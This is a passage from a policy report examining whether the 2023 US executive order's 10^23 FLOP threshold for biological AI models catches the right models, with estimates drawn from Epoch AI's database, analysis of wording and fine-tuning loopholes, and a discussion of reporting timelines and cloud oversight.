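AlphaFold 3 is mainly a structure predictor. A user describes some molecules, and the model predicts the shape they take together. RFdiffusion is a design tool that turns random noise, step by step, into the shape of a protein that need not exist in nature. By Rivera's figures, training AlphaFold 3 took about 645 times as much compute as training RFdiffusion. The threshold would miss RFdiffusion but would catch AlphaFold 3 if AlphaFold 3's training data count as sequence data.

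This would be a clear failure if designing proteins were more dangerous than predicting their structures. Rivera thinks it could be, but the case is weaker than it looks from the compute figures. Researchers design proteins mainly for medicines and materials, and the National Academies committee expected the harm from a single designed molecule to stay local. No public assessment has established that RFdiffusion has a capability of concern, so it is too early to call it a false negative. Still, a dangerous design tool might be trained in the future with just as little compute.

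A defender of the threshold could fairly say that it was never meant for tools like RFdiffusion, because the order was about foundation models and a specialised design tool isn't one, however much compute it uses. Someone who worries about specialised tools therefore needs a different trigger, because lowering this one would catch more models without changing what it measures.

The threshold would catch AlphaFold 3, whose developer already controlled access to it, but miss RFdiffusion, which the Baker laboratory let anyone download. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, limited outside users to ten submissions a day and restricted which small molecules they could model. Some researchers objected in an open letter that they could not evaluate the model properly under those limits.

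Other large models fit the same pattern. EvolutionaryScale never released the version of ESM3 that crossed the threshold. Brixi and colleagues made Evo 2 fully open, but they trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. When they tested the model on proteins from viruses that infect humans, its scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect those proteins. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov announced that Epoch AI's dataset had expanded to more than 360 biological models, and found that fewer than 3 per cent of them had any safeguards. The most capable models, including ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

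A high compute threshold tends to catch developers who have already thought about misuse. Their reports would still be useful, since officials could check whether their voluntary precautions work. But the threshold would miss the much larger part of the field where such precautions are rare.

### The rest of the field

The largest survey of biological AI is a database that Epoch AI published in 2026, commissioned by the grant-maker Sentinel Bio. It covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The researchers searched academic databases and preprint servers and found roughly 34,000 candidate papers. A language model screened the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and another extracted details such as each model's size, purpose and training data. Researchers reviewed 72 notable models by hand. The other 1,124 entries rely on automated annotation, apart from a manual check of any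 reported safeguards, so individual details may be wrong even where the overall pattern is right.

About half the models in the database design or analyse proteins or small molecules. Another 13 per cent deal with genetic modification, and roughly 13 per cent are general-purpose, a group that includes both leading language models and biological foundation models such as ESM3 and Evo 2. Universities produced the vast majority of the models, although companies produced more of the notable ones.

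Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for biological models range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 would finish the smallest of these training runs in about four minutes, and a thousand H100s would finish the largest in a month. The largest used about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading general-purpose models. Estimates are scarce because biological models vary so much in design that no single formula covers them. Epoch's earlier, smaller dataset had better coverage, but it still had estimates for only 40 to 45 per cent of its models.

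Even when a model's compute figure is missing, its size limits how much compute its training could plausibly have used. In its early survey, Epoch AI estimated that the main public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, or roughly 1.4 trillion amino acids. A protein language model trained once on all of them would need about 12 billion parameters to reach 10^23 FLOP. A model with 100 million parameters would have to train on the whole collection about 120 times. Most models in the 2026 database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, so most of those that learn from protein sequences are almost certainly below the threshold.

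DNA models can cross the threshold with fewer parameters than protein models because they have more training data. A model trained on Evo 2's 9.3 trillion tokens would reach 10^23 with only 1.8 billion parameters. The threshold is therefore easier to cross for developers of DNA models, for reasons unrelated to risk.

### Why models that predict pathogen properties tend to be small

One group of models in the 2026 database predicts properties of pathogens. Epoch AI describes this group as smaller than the main design categories but particularly relevant to biosecurity. These models are probably among the furthest below the threshold. This is an inference from the data available for training them, because very few models of any kind have compute estimates.

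For pathogens, the supply of training tokens is small. UniProtKB, a major protein database, held 252 million entries when Epoch AI first surveyed the field, and about 2 per cent of them were viral. That is around 5 million sequences, or a billion amino acids at an average length of 200. A model with 100 million parameters that went through all of them ten times would take:

6 × 10^8 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP

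This is about 17,000 times below the threshold. To reach 10^23 with ten passes over the same data, a developer would need a model with 1.7 trillion parameters, far larger than any biological model in the table above.

Nobody would have a good reason to build one, because a model with many more parameters than examples can memorise the examples without learning a rule that applies to new ones. The shortage of examples is worse for a model that must learn from measured traits, which are much scarcer than sequences. Some viral genome databases are large, such as GISAID, which holds influenza and coronavirus sequences and supplied training data for 38 of the surveyed models. But many sequences from the same few viruses are close copies of one another, so a model learns little from each new one.

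The task also keeps these models small. A predictor may only have to produce one score or sort sequences into a few classes, whereas a foundation model has to learn enough about sequences in general to generate new ones. Developers can also fine-tune an existing protein model, and about a fifth of all models in the 2026 database are fine-tuned from another model. Whether the original model's compute should count towards the new model's total depends on how the rule counts compute.

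If scientists assembled a much larger set of measurements, developers could train bigger predictors, and some might eventually approach the threshold. But even a large increase in the data would leave the compute far below 10^23, so useful predictors would probably appear before any reached the threshold. The early warning that the rule was designed to provide would then come late or not at all.

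### What a lower threshold would catch

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold, but it is hard to say how many models this would add because nobody has published a count for each possible level. Epoch AI's early survey plotted the training compute of 46 systems from 2018 to 2023. One exceeded 10^23, and over a dozen were within a factor of ten of that level, so a threshold of 10^22 would have caught at least 13.

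Below that level, any count depends on how the other 33 systems are assumed to be distributed. These estimates assume that they fall between 10^17, the smallest value in the 2026 database, and 10^22. If they were spread evenly across the five tenfold ranges, each range would hold six or seven. If each range, starting from the top, held half of the remaining systems, the first would hold about 16 and the second about eight. The table gives the results for both distributions, with the computation that each threshold represents.

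| Threshold | Time on one H100 | Rental at $2.82 an hour | Systems caught, out of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.9 years | about $196,000 | 1 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 9.5 months | about $19,600 | at least 13 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 29 days | about $1,960 | roughly 20 to 30 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.9 days | about $196 | roughly 26 to 38 |

Lowering the threshold to 10^22 would have added about a dozen models at the time, few enough for a small office to review. The models that Epoch AI names at this level are ESM-2, ProtBERT, ProtT5-XXL and the Nucleotide Transformer, which are all language models for proteins or DNA. The lower threshold would mostly have added smaller models of the same kind as those above 10^23, and it would still have missed RFdiffusion by a factor of about 47.

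A threshold of 10^21 would catch at most 30 of the 46 systems and would miss RFdiffusion by a factor of nearly five. Lowering it to 10^20 would catch RFdiffusion by a factor of about two. None of these thresholds would catch GEMME, the predictor with only a handful of parameters.

A threshold of 10^20 FLOP would cover ordinary laboratory work. DNABERT, a 2021 model that finds regulatory regions in DNA, trained for about 25 days on eight Nvidia 2080 Ti consumer graphics cards. Its training compute was 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP when calculated from the hardware and 8.1 × 10^19 when calculated from its parameters and data. Epoch AI combines the two into an estimate of about 1.1 × 10^20. The threshold would therefore apply to DNABERT by one standard method but not by the other. Disputes over which method to use would be common at that level, and many of the people who had to settle them would be academics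 with no compliance staff.

The count of 46 systems also underestimates the number of reports, because the field has grown since 2023 and the early survey concentrated on well-known models. If between a quarter and a half of the 1,196 models in the 2026 database exceeded 10^20, developers would have had to file about 300 to 600 reports. Nobody knows the real share, but several hundred reports is plausible.

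Most of those reports would be false positives. Public information isn't enough to check how many, partly because RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 13 of 57 tools "Red" in their risk index without publishing which ones. If one model in twenty were high-risk, as in the earlier hypothetical example, about 60 of the 1,196 models would be high-risk. If risk had no relation to compute, a threshold that caught half of all models would catch about 30 of those 60, along with nearly 570 low-risk models, and would miss the other 30.

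The number of false positives depends on whether high-risk models tend to use more or less compute than others. If they tend to use less, as the pathogen-property predictors give some reason to expect, there would be more false positives, and lowering the threshold would add paperwork faster than useful warnings until it covered nearly every model. A government that wanted to hear about every biological model could instead ask developers to register them.

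### How fast models cross a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold catches more models over time as developers train successors with more compute. The time this takes depends on the growth rate:

years to cross = ln(threshold ÷ current compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Training compute for a line of models that starts at 10^22 FLOP has to grow tenfold to reach 10^23. That takes ln(10) ÷ ln(8), or about 1.1 years, if compute grows eightfold a year, and 3.3 years if it only doubles each year. The table also shows how long it would take a design tool that started at RFdiffusion's level.

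| Yearly growth in training compute | From 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | From RFdiffusion's level to 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 1.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 3.7-fold | 1.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 2.2-fold | 2.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 8.9 years |

When the order was new, the fastest of these rates seemed realistic. In its early survey, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown 8.7- to 10.4-fold a year over the previous six years, depending on whether it excluded the smallest 20, 30 or 40 per cent of each year's models. It excluded them because small training runs continue alongside large ones and obscure the trend among large models, but it had no principled way to choose the cutoff. At these growth rates, most of the dozen or so models just below the threshold would have had successors above it by early 2025.

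With the larger dataset, Villalobos and Atanasov later reported rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and a marked slowdown afterwards. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier estimate, which came from fitting a single trend to the whole period and so averaged the fast years with the slower ones. The later analysis allowed the growth rate to change over time. The 3.7-fold rate for protein language models and the 2.2-fold rate for specialised ones, both given earlier, come from a separate analysis by Epoch AI.

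The evidence for the bend is suggestive but thin. Epoch AI kept only models that ranked among the top four in their category by training compute when they appeared, which left 18 protein language models and 17 specialised ones. It then compared a straight trend with a bent one, using a statistical score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity. The bent trend scored better in both categories, but when Epoch AI repeated the comparison on random resamples of the data, the straight trend sometimes did better.

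The growth rates also depend on which models are included. For protein language models, the recent rate is 4-fold a year if the analysis includes only the largest model at each date, and 2.7-fold if it includes the top ten. For specialised models, the corresponding rates are 2.3-fold and 4.3-fold, but the 4.3-fold estimate has a range from 0.3 to 22, which is too wide to be useful. A regulator could reasonably conclude that growth has slowed, but could not plan around a precise rate.

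The largest training runs since then fit the slower rate better. The record rose from about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for xTrimoPGLM-100B in mid-2023 to 2.25 × 10^24 for Evo 2 in February 2025, or about 2.3-fold a year. Eightfold annual growth would have brought the record to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP by then, nearly eight times Evo 2's compute. Two models are weak evidence, especially since one was trained on proteins and the other on genomes.

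With compute growing at the slower rates, a fixed threshold set near the top of the field in 2023 stays near the top for several years. If compute had kept growing eightfold a year, the threshold would soon have caught many ordinary models, and officials would have had to raise it repeatedly.

Over the next few years, the additional models caught by a fixed threshold would mainly be protein and genome language models. The largest protein language models already use about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised models, and on Epoch AI's central estimates their compute is growing faster. If the compute used for a design tool like RFdiffusion grew 2.2-fold a year from its 2023 level, its successors would not cross 10^23 until about 2031. They might never cross it, because a developer who can improve a design tool with better data or a better method has no need to use hundreds of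 times more compute.

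## Which models do the rule's wording and its way of counting leave out?

A model can take more than 10^23 FLOP to train and still fall outside the 2023 order's biological threshold, which applied only to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". The order also didn't specify whether a fine-tuned model's total includes its base model's compute, and it provided no way to count several models that work together. Each gap can be at least partly closed, but most fixes would extend the rule to more developers or require figures that nobody collects.

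### "Primarily"

Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, is the usual example of a model that the word "primarily" may exclude. Its developers used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it on scientific papers and knowledge bases, including the protein database UniProt and the genetic database RefSeq. Epoch AI judged that Galactica was probably exempt because biological data made up a minority of its training data. Halstead lists it among the few models that the reporting requirements covered, but he doesn't discuss the word "primarily", and elsewhere in the same article he says the threshold may apply to only one existing model. Epoch AI's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "primarily".

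The same exemption could cover much larger models. Epoch AI points out that the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences come to about 1.4 trillion tokens, while a language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from about 10 trillion. Such a model could therefore train on every known protein sequence, and biology would still make up only 14 per cent of its data. Its training compute would also be a tenth of the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so its developer would have nothing to report.

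If each token takes the same amount of arithmetic, the protein sequences would account for 14 per cent of the compute, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 14 times the biological threshold and more than ESM3's whole training run. Epoch AI thinks such a model might match or exceed smaller, purely biological models that do have to be reported. Epoch AI doesn't test this, and a model trained mostly on text may learn less biology than a dedicated one.

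Even "a majority of the data" has several meanings. One token of English text covers about four letters, while a protein model usually processes one amino acid per token. A dataset with a trillion amino acids and four trillion letters of text is therefore half biological by tokens but a fifth biological by letters. The share also depends on whether repeated data is counted each time it is used. If a model is trained on a trillion biological tokens three times and two trillion text tokens once, biological data makes up a third of the distinct tokens but 60 per cent of the tokens processed.

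Mixed models are no longer rare. *Lost in Tokenization* (2025) describes Galactica and two newer ones, NatureLM and Intern-S1. NatureLM was trained on proteins, nucleic acids and small molecules in a single sequence format. Intern-S1 handles several kinds of scientific data and uses 28 billion of its parameters at a time. By the usual formula, training a model with that many active parameters crosses 10^23 FLOP after about 600 billion tokens. Whether its developer would have to report it would then depend on the mix of training data.

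One repair is to drop the majority test and count only the compute that a model spends on biological data:

biological training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × biological tokens

A model would cross the threshold when this figure exceeded 10^23, regardless of how much text it was also trained on. As the total rose, a smaller share of biological data would be enough to cross the threshold.

| Total training compute (FLOP) | Biological share at which the model crosses 10^23 |
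|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 | 50% |
| 10^24 | 10% |
| 10^25 | 1% |
| 10^26 | 0.1% |

This test would easily catch Epoch AI's hypothetical model. It would catch Galactica only if the model had processed more than about 139 billion biological tokens. The drawback is that a large chatbot (bottom of the table) could cross the threshold because of a small collection of sequences that adds little to what it can do. Its developer would also have to search trillions of tokens for biological data, but only a few companies train models that large, and they can afford the search.

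### "Biological sequence data"

On an ordinary reading, sequence data are the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) gives some support to that narrow reading, because the drafters wrote "sequence" in the threshold even though they used a broader term, "omics", elsewhere. The order defines omics as the biomolecules that make up a cell, including nucleic acids, proteins and metabolites (the small molecules that cells make and use), and uses the term where it calls for a study of the security implications of government datasets.

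Whether AlphaFold 3 counts depends on how its training data are classified, because its published compute is only slightly above 10^23. It learned to predict structures from records of known ones. Each record contains a sequence, so someone could argue that AlphaFold 3 trained on sequence data throughout. But by volume, each record is mostly structural data, because an average amino acid is one letter in the sequence and about eight non-hydrogen atoms in the structure, each with three coordinates. The balance could shift again if the count included the many related sequences that models of this type use for each protein.

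A similar doubt applies to ESM3, which combines sequence with structure and other information, although Halstead counted it as covered.

Structures and small molecules are common kinds of training data. Epoch AI identified the training datasets of 1,009 models in its 2026 database. The Protein Data Bank, which holds structures, was the most common source, with 159 models. UniProt was second with 93, and ChEMBL, a database used mainly to design small-molecule drugs, was third with 69. Chemists often write a small molecule as a string of characters that stand for atoms and bonds. A model can read that string as a sequence, but few biologists would call it a biological sequence.

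It is less clear whether laboratory measurements count as sequence data. A typical dataset pairs each variant of a protein with a number, such as how well it binds to another molecule. The variant is a sequence, but the number, which makes the dataset valuable, is not. This ambiguity hardly matters at a threshold of 10^23, because models that learn from measurements are usually tiny, but it would matter a great deal if a government lowered the threshold.

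The simplest repair would be to list the kinds of training data the rule covers: DNA, RNA or protein sequences, the structures of those molecules, and measurements of what they do. That would settle whether the wording includes AlphaFold 3 and ESM3, and it would add few reports, since few biological models of any kind exceed 10^23 operations. Adding small molecules is harder to justify in a rule aimed at pandemics, because they don't reproduce or spread from person to person.

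### Who must report, and how large a model must be

Section 4.2 of the order required "companies" to report on their models, while its clause on computing clusters covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". Read literally, this difference would exempt universities, which produce most biological models, from reporting their models.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register would have closed this gap for the general threshold. It defined a company as any organised group of persons, which could include academic institutions and research centres. It also limited the reporting duty to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. The duty would not have covered developers working entirely abroad, and the one biological model known to exceed 10^23 in 2023, xTrimoPGLM-100B, was Chinese.

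A minimum model size may also have applied. The duty to report concerned "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines as having at least tens of billions of parameters, but the interim thresholds applied to "any model" above the stated compute. If a model had to meet both the size and compute conditions, a genome model with 2 billion parameters would have been exempt even if its training took 10^23 FLOP, which is possible because genome datasets are so large. The Commerce proposal is also ambiguous. Its introduction says the requirements are meant for dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions, while its operative text refers to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations.

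A regulator could fix each of these problems with one sentence. The 2024 proposal didn't resolve either one for biological models, because the department left those models to a separate survey.

### Fine-tuned models

In its 2026 database, Epoch AI found 253 fine-tuned models, about a fifth of the total. Of these, 58 were based on ESM-2, 15 on ProtBERT, and seven each on AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2.

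The order refers to a model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. That quantity could include only the developer's own training run, or also the training of any earlier models the model was built on. The Commerce proposal counts fine-tuning as training, but its threshold applies to a "training run", and it doesn't say whether two runs by different developers count as one.

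Counting a model's whole training history would affect derived models unevenly. The largest ESM-2 model took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, so none of the 58 models derived from ESM-2 would cross the threshold unless its developer added a large training run. Every model derived from the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 would inherit 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. A graduate student who fine-tuned Evo 2 for a day on eight H100 chips would have to file a report, despite adding only about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/360 of the threshold. If each run counted separately, the student and nearly everyone else who fine-tunes a biological model would be exempt.

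Heim and Koessler would count only the original training run. They argue that scaling laws describe that run and that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to its compute. The largest share they know of for a big model is about 14 per cent, although one small robotics model used twice as much compute for fine-tuning as for its original training. They also think remeasuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical because other developers make so many of them. Fine-tuning and similar improvements can still improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so they suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. For biology, that would mean a threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

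*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos chose that level because language models improve by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, when fine-tuning reaches 14.4 per cent. The smaller version of Evo 2 took about 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning it with 15 per cent more compute would add 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP and bring the total to 1.08 × 10^23, just over the threshold. For the larger version, 15 per cent is 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would exceed the threshold by itself.

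SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, took an approach that might suit biology better. It set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, for anyone who fine-tuned a model the bill already covered. The operations figure is 30 per cent of the bill's main threshold. The same proportion of the biological threshold would be 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $59,000 in chip rental at $2.82 an hour. At that level, the graduate student would not have to report, but a laboratory that substantially retrained Evo 2 would.

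No one knows how many fine-tuned biological models would cross any of these thresholds, because few developers publish their compute. As Epoch AI notes, later training can restore abilities that a developer left out of an open-weight model, and this can take far less compute than any threshold.

### Compute that the count omits

A developer can also benefit from compute that never appears in the new model's total. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Those outputs already reflect many of the patterns in the teacher's training data, so the student needs less training to reach similar performance. In model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it instead of starting again. Compute can also be used after training in place of some training compute, for example when a user has a protein model generate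 a thousand designs instead of one and keeps the design with the best score.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute each technique can save. The last column of the table applies their estimates to a model that would otherwise need 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the biological threshold.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Remaining training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
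| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to about 10-fold | As low as 2 × 10^22 |
| Model expansion | 20 to 76% | 4.8 × 10^22 to 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 100 to 1,000 times more computation at use | About 100-fold | About 2 × 10^21 |

The savings could take the model below the threshold in every row, although a small saving from expansion would not be enough. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for the savings when they calculate a model's compute. For instance, a student model trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP might be counted as using 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

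These estimates come from language-model experiments that were not designed to measure compute savings. Applying them to biology also assumes that more training makes a model better at the task. That assumption fails for some protein models, whose mid-sized versions predict the effects of mutations better than the largest ones. If a regulator multiplied every distilled protein model's compute by ten, the result would often have no clear meaning.

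Synthetic data raise a similar difficulty, because a model trained on another model's output benefits from the compute used to produce that output. Such data are abundant in biology. Epoch AI counted about 213,000 experimentally determined structures in the Protein Data Bank, compared with 214 million AI-predicted structures in AlphaFoldDB and 772 million in ESMAtlas. Predicted structures outnumber experimental ones by more than 4,000 to one.

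Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act, an explanatory passage quoted by Heim and Koessler, counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward a general-purpose model's cumulative compute. This works when one company generates the data and trains the model, but is a poor fit for a public database. Users may not know how much compute went into the database, and if they did, hundreds of laboratories would each add the same operations to their totals. A sensible rule would count the compute behind synthetic data only if the developer generated the data or paid for it.

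The computation users do with a model is the hardest to include, because the developer can't know the amount before release and may never learn it if the weights are open. A count that depended on later use would therefore lose one of the main advantages of training compute, which is that the developer can know it in advance.

### Models that work together

The threshold applied to each model separately, but researchers often use several in sequence. One might propose a protein, a second predict its structure and a third estimate how well it binds to its target. Together they can complete a task that none of them can do alone.

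Tools used in combination can still fall below the threshold when their training compute is added together. Three specialised tools that took 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP total 1.11 × 10^22, about a ninth of the threshold. The order's thresholds apply to AI models, which the Federal Register text defines as components of an information system. It defines an AI system more broadly, as any software, hardware or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI. A rule that covered systems could reach a combination of tools, but the combination would have no training run of its own to measure.

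General-purpose language models make combinations easier to assemble. An agent is a language model set up to plan, use other software and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. When Halstead wrote, agents could not yet operate biological tools well enough to help a novice. But Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, cites a June 2026 RAND study in which agents completed initial tasks in choosing and operating several biological tools. Completing a research project takes much more than choosing a tool and getting it to run.

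The brief argues that agents and tools together may have capabilities that do not appear when developers test either alone. It describes two ways this could increase risk. Agents could reduce the expertise needed to use existing tools, for example by choosing one, preparing the input and explaining the result. They could also help skilled users do more advanced work by coordinating many tools or building new ones for narrow tasks. The brief is based on consultations with experts and mostly describes what "may" happen, so it is better evidence of the companies' concerns than of what agents can do.

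If an agent can build a narrow tool when a user needs one, the tool might never appear in a paper or a database. Its training compute would be trivial, and reporting it would make little sense. It would then be more practical to place a duty on the agent's developer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers test agents and biological tools in combination and monitor agents' tool use separately from ordinary chatbot conversations. For riskier work, it suggests access restrictions, logs and human review. It also cites RAND experiments from July 2026 as evidence that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough.

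The order could have produced some of this information, but only indirectly. If a company had tested a language model above the general threshold for biological weapons risks with biological tools connected, its report would have included the results. But the order didn't require such a test, and a language model below 10^26 operations could use the same tools without any report.

A government could require the test from companies that offer agents to the public. That would cover a few large firms instead of the hundreds of groups that make biological tools, but it would miss anyone who connects the tools to an open-weight language model on their own computers. Epoch AI's database could partly address that problem, because it includes research agents as a category and records which biological models each agent uses. Officials could use such a list to see which tools people most often combine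 and decide which combinations to test first.

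## Would a report reach a government in time to matter?

Even if a compute threshold covered the right models, a report would help only if it contained information about the risk and reached officials while they could still influence the model's training or release. Both conditions are harder to meet for biological models than for large chatbots. Universities build most biological models, many developers release theirs openly, and very few document any risk assessment before release. A government would also struggle to find an unreported training run of 10^23 FLOP.

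### Who would have to report

Only a few companies train the leading general-purpose language models, and officials already know who they are. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security presented its 2024 reporting proposal as a rule for the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers. According to the Federal Register, the bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies.

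Developers of biological models are more varied. Universities developed the largest share of models in Epoch AI's 2026 database, followed by research institutes and companies. Companies developed the largest share of the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable, based on signs such as frequent citation or a well-known developer. Most models in the database come from the United States and China, with far fewer from the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

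Epoch AI identified the organisations behind 865 of the models, and 249 of these (29 per cent) involved organisations from more than one country. The true share is probably higher, because Epoch AI recorded where each organisation has its headquarters, not where its researchers work.

Halstead argues that such a dispersed field will find it harder to regulate itself or comply with rules, and that some developers might move abroad to avoid regulation. The number of developers is not yet the main difficulty at 10^23 FLOP, because the four well-known models above that level came from four groups, and an official could contact all of them in a day. Dispersal would matter much more if a government lowered the threshold far enough to cover ordinary laboratory work.

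### How far a national rule reaches

xTrimoPGLM-100B shows why a national rule can miss important models. People usually describe it as Chinese, and its funding and hardware support that. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, thank the Chinese company Zhipu.AI for the computing resources and acknowledge Chinese research grants. But their footnotes place the project leader at BioMap Research in California, and describe the work of the researcher who trained the model as part of an internship there.

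The Commerce proposal covered anyone located in the United States, so a similar rule for biology might have applied if the researchers were physically in California. American officials would still have had little power to make Zhipu.AI hand over its computing records. In an international collaboration, the duty to report could depend on which partner runs the training.

The model was once closed, but Chen and colleagues now offer its trained weights for download. According to BioMap's *xTrimoPGLM-1B-MLM* page, the released version of the 100-billion-parameter model is compressed, which means it stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. Anyone in the United States can therefore obtain a model that American officials may never have received a report on.

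### Before training or at release

A developer can't recall open weights after other people have copied them. A report filed after an open release may help officials prepare for misuse, but it comes too late for them to ask the developer to hold the model back.

Epoch AI found open weights for about 23 per cent of the models in its database, or roughly 275. About 58 per cent had open inference code, the software that runs a trained model, but this is of little use without the weights. Another route is to train the model again, which others can do if the developer shares both the training code and the data. Training code was open for 28 per cent of models and data for 46 per cent. Training again is cheap for a small model and costs about $196,000 in chip rental for one at the threshold.

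The figure for open weights is probably too low. Halstead wrote that users could download the vast majority of cutting-edge biological tools. He was describing the leading tools rather than the whole field, which may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's automated annotation may explain another part. It recorded weights as open only if the paper explicitly said so, which would leave out weights that a developer posted online but didn't mention in the paper.

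The 2023 order covered planned training as well as training under way, so reports could have reached officials before a model existed. The Commerce proposal would have required developers to notify officials each quarter of any large training run planned for the next six months. Officials would then have sent questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer.

Suppose a laboratory starts training on 1 May with 100 H100 chips. It reaches 10^23 FLOP on 30 May and releases the weights on 13 June. A two-week gap between training and publication is realistic. The first version of *xTrimoPGLM* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) covered training up to 30 June 2023 and appeared on 14 July, although the model was still being trained.

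| | Laboratory decides on 10 April | Laboratory decides on 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Notification due | 15 April | 15 July |
| Answers due, if officials send questions the same day | 15 May | 14 August |
| Timing of answers | 29 days before release | 62 days after release |

A ten-day difference in when the laboratory decides delays the answers by three months. This is less of a problem at the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A company would need about 100,000 H100s to finish a run of that size in 29 days, so it would have to plan well ahead. A laboratory can rent 100 chips at much shorter notice.

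A rule for biology could instead tie reporting deadlines to the model's training and release dates. A short notice before training would let officials discuss security, the choice of training data and plans for release, though it could not include test results. A fuller report a few weeks before release could include them, but by then the model would be harder to change. Requiring both would add little work for a developer that is already writing a paper.

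Even a timely report doesn't give officials the power to delay a release. Under the order, they would have had to persuade the developer or use some other law. Halstead thinks governments may eventually need an approval system for especially high-risk tools.

### What a report could contain

Most developers of biological models could answer the order's questions about training plans and security, but few would have much to report about risk. Epoch AI found a documented pre-release risk assessment for only 2.5 per cent of models, or about 30. It counted formal processes, such as a written analysis of possible misuse or a consultation with biosecurity experts. Leading language models account for 60 per cent of those assessments, which leaves about a dozen other models, including Evo 2.

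Safeguards are similarly rare. Epoch AI found them in 3.2 per cent of all models, including 95 per cent of leading language models but just 1.4 per cent of the rest. The published percentages imply that about 17 models outside the leading group had any safeguard. About 11 of these had technical measures added after training, six were trained on data that excluded dangerous sequences, and one had a filter on requests or outputs. Some had more than one type of safeguard. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards worked.

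These figures cover only what developers documented. Epoch AI did not count statements that a model's benefits outweigh its risks, because they describe an opinion, not an action. Some laboratories may have taken precautions that they never wrote about, and a reporting duty would reveal those. In many other cases, the developer would have to report that it had done no risk assessment, and an official still would not know whether the model was dangerous.

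To learn more, a government would have to require an assessment as well as a report, and choose the kind of assessment carefully. Halstead explains that testers of a chatbot mostly check whether it gives non-experts dangerous knowledge that experts already have. Testers of a biological tool may need to check whether it can produce dangerous knowledge that nobody has yet, and confirming the result could require hazardous laboratory work. Requiring such tests for every reported model could therefore create some of the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

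A written assessment would be safer. The developer could state what the model is for, whether it was trained on data from human pathogens, which experts were consulted and how the model will be released. Halstead proposes that governments regularly review the published literature. Officials would list the capabilities that worry them, look for published evidence that existing models have them, and keep the findings confidential. Such reviews avoid new experiments but miss unpublished models, which developers' reports could cover.

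### How a regulator could find an unreported run

A university cluster with 64 H100s, or eight standard servers, could complete a training run at the biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP in about 45 days. *Modeling Protein Using Large-scale Pretrain Language Model* (2021) describes training on 480 of Nvidia's older V100 chips for about three weeks. The same number of H100s would reach the threshold in six days. The order's separate duty to report large computing clusters would not have covered either cluster, because it began at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s.

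Cloud providers could help with runs on rented chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could use the billing and technical data they already hold to estimate how much compute a customer has used and whether it went into training a model. However, a provider can't tell what kind of data the model was trained on without access to the customer's code and data. That matters little for the general threshold, which applies to any large model. At the biological threshold, the provider would see a run of 69,000 chip-hours but wouldn't know whether the model was trained on proteins or on customer reviews.

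A provider could ask customers to declare whether they are training on biological data, and a false declaration could carry a penalty. Heim and colleagues also suggest that "confidential computing" services might one day let customers prove what they declare without revealing the data, though this needs more research. They designed their scheme for customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. A run at the biological threshold costs at least 50 times less, so providers would have to question many more customers.

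The 2023 order gave cloud providers a narrower role. It directed the government to require them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. These rules could have extended American oversight to some foreign developers, but they did not cover domestic customers, including American universities.

Many developers also don't depend on commercial clouds. *ProtTrans* (2020), an early project on protein language models, used 5,616 chips on Summit, a US government supercomputer, as well as Google's cloud. A government could make reporting a condition of using its own supercomputers, but a university that trains a model on its own cluster has no outside provider to check it.

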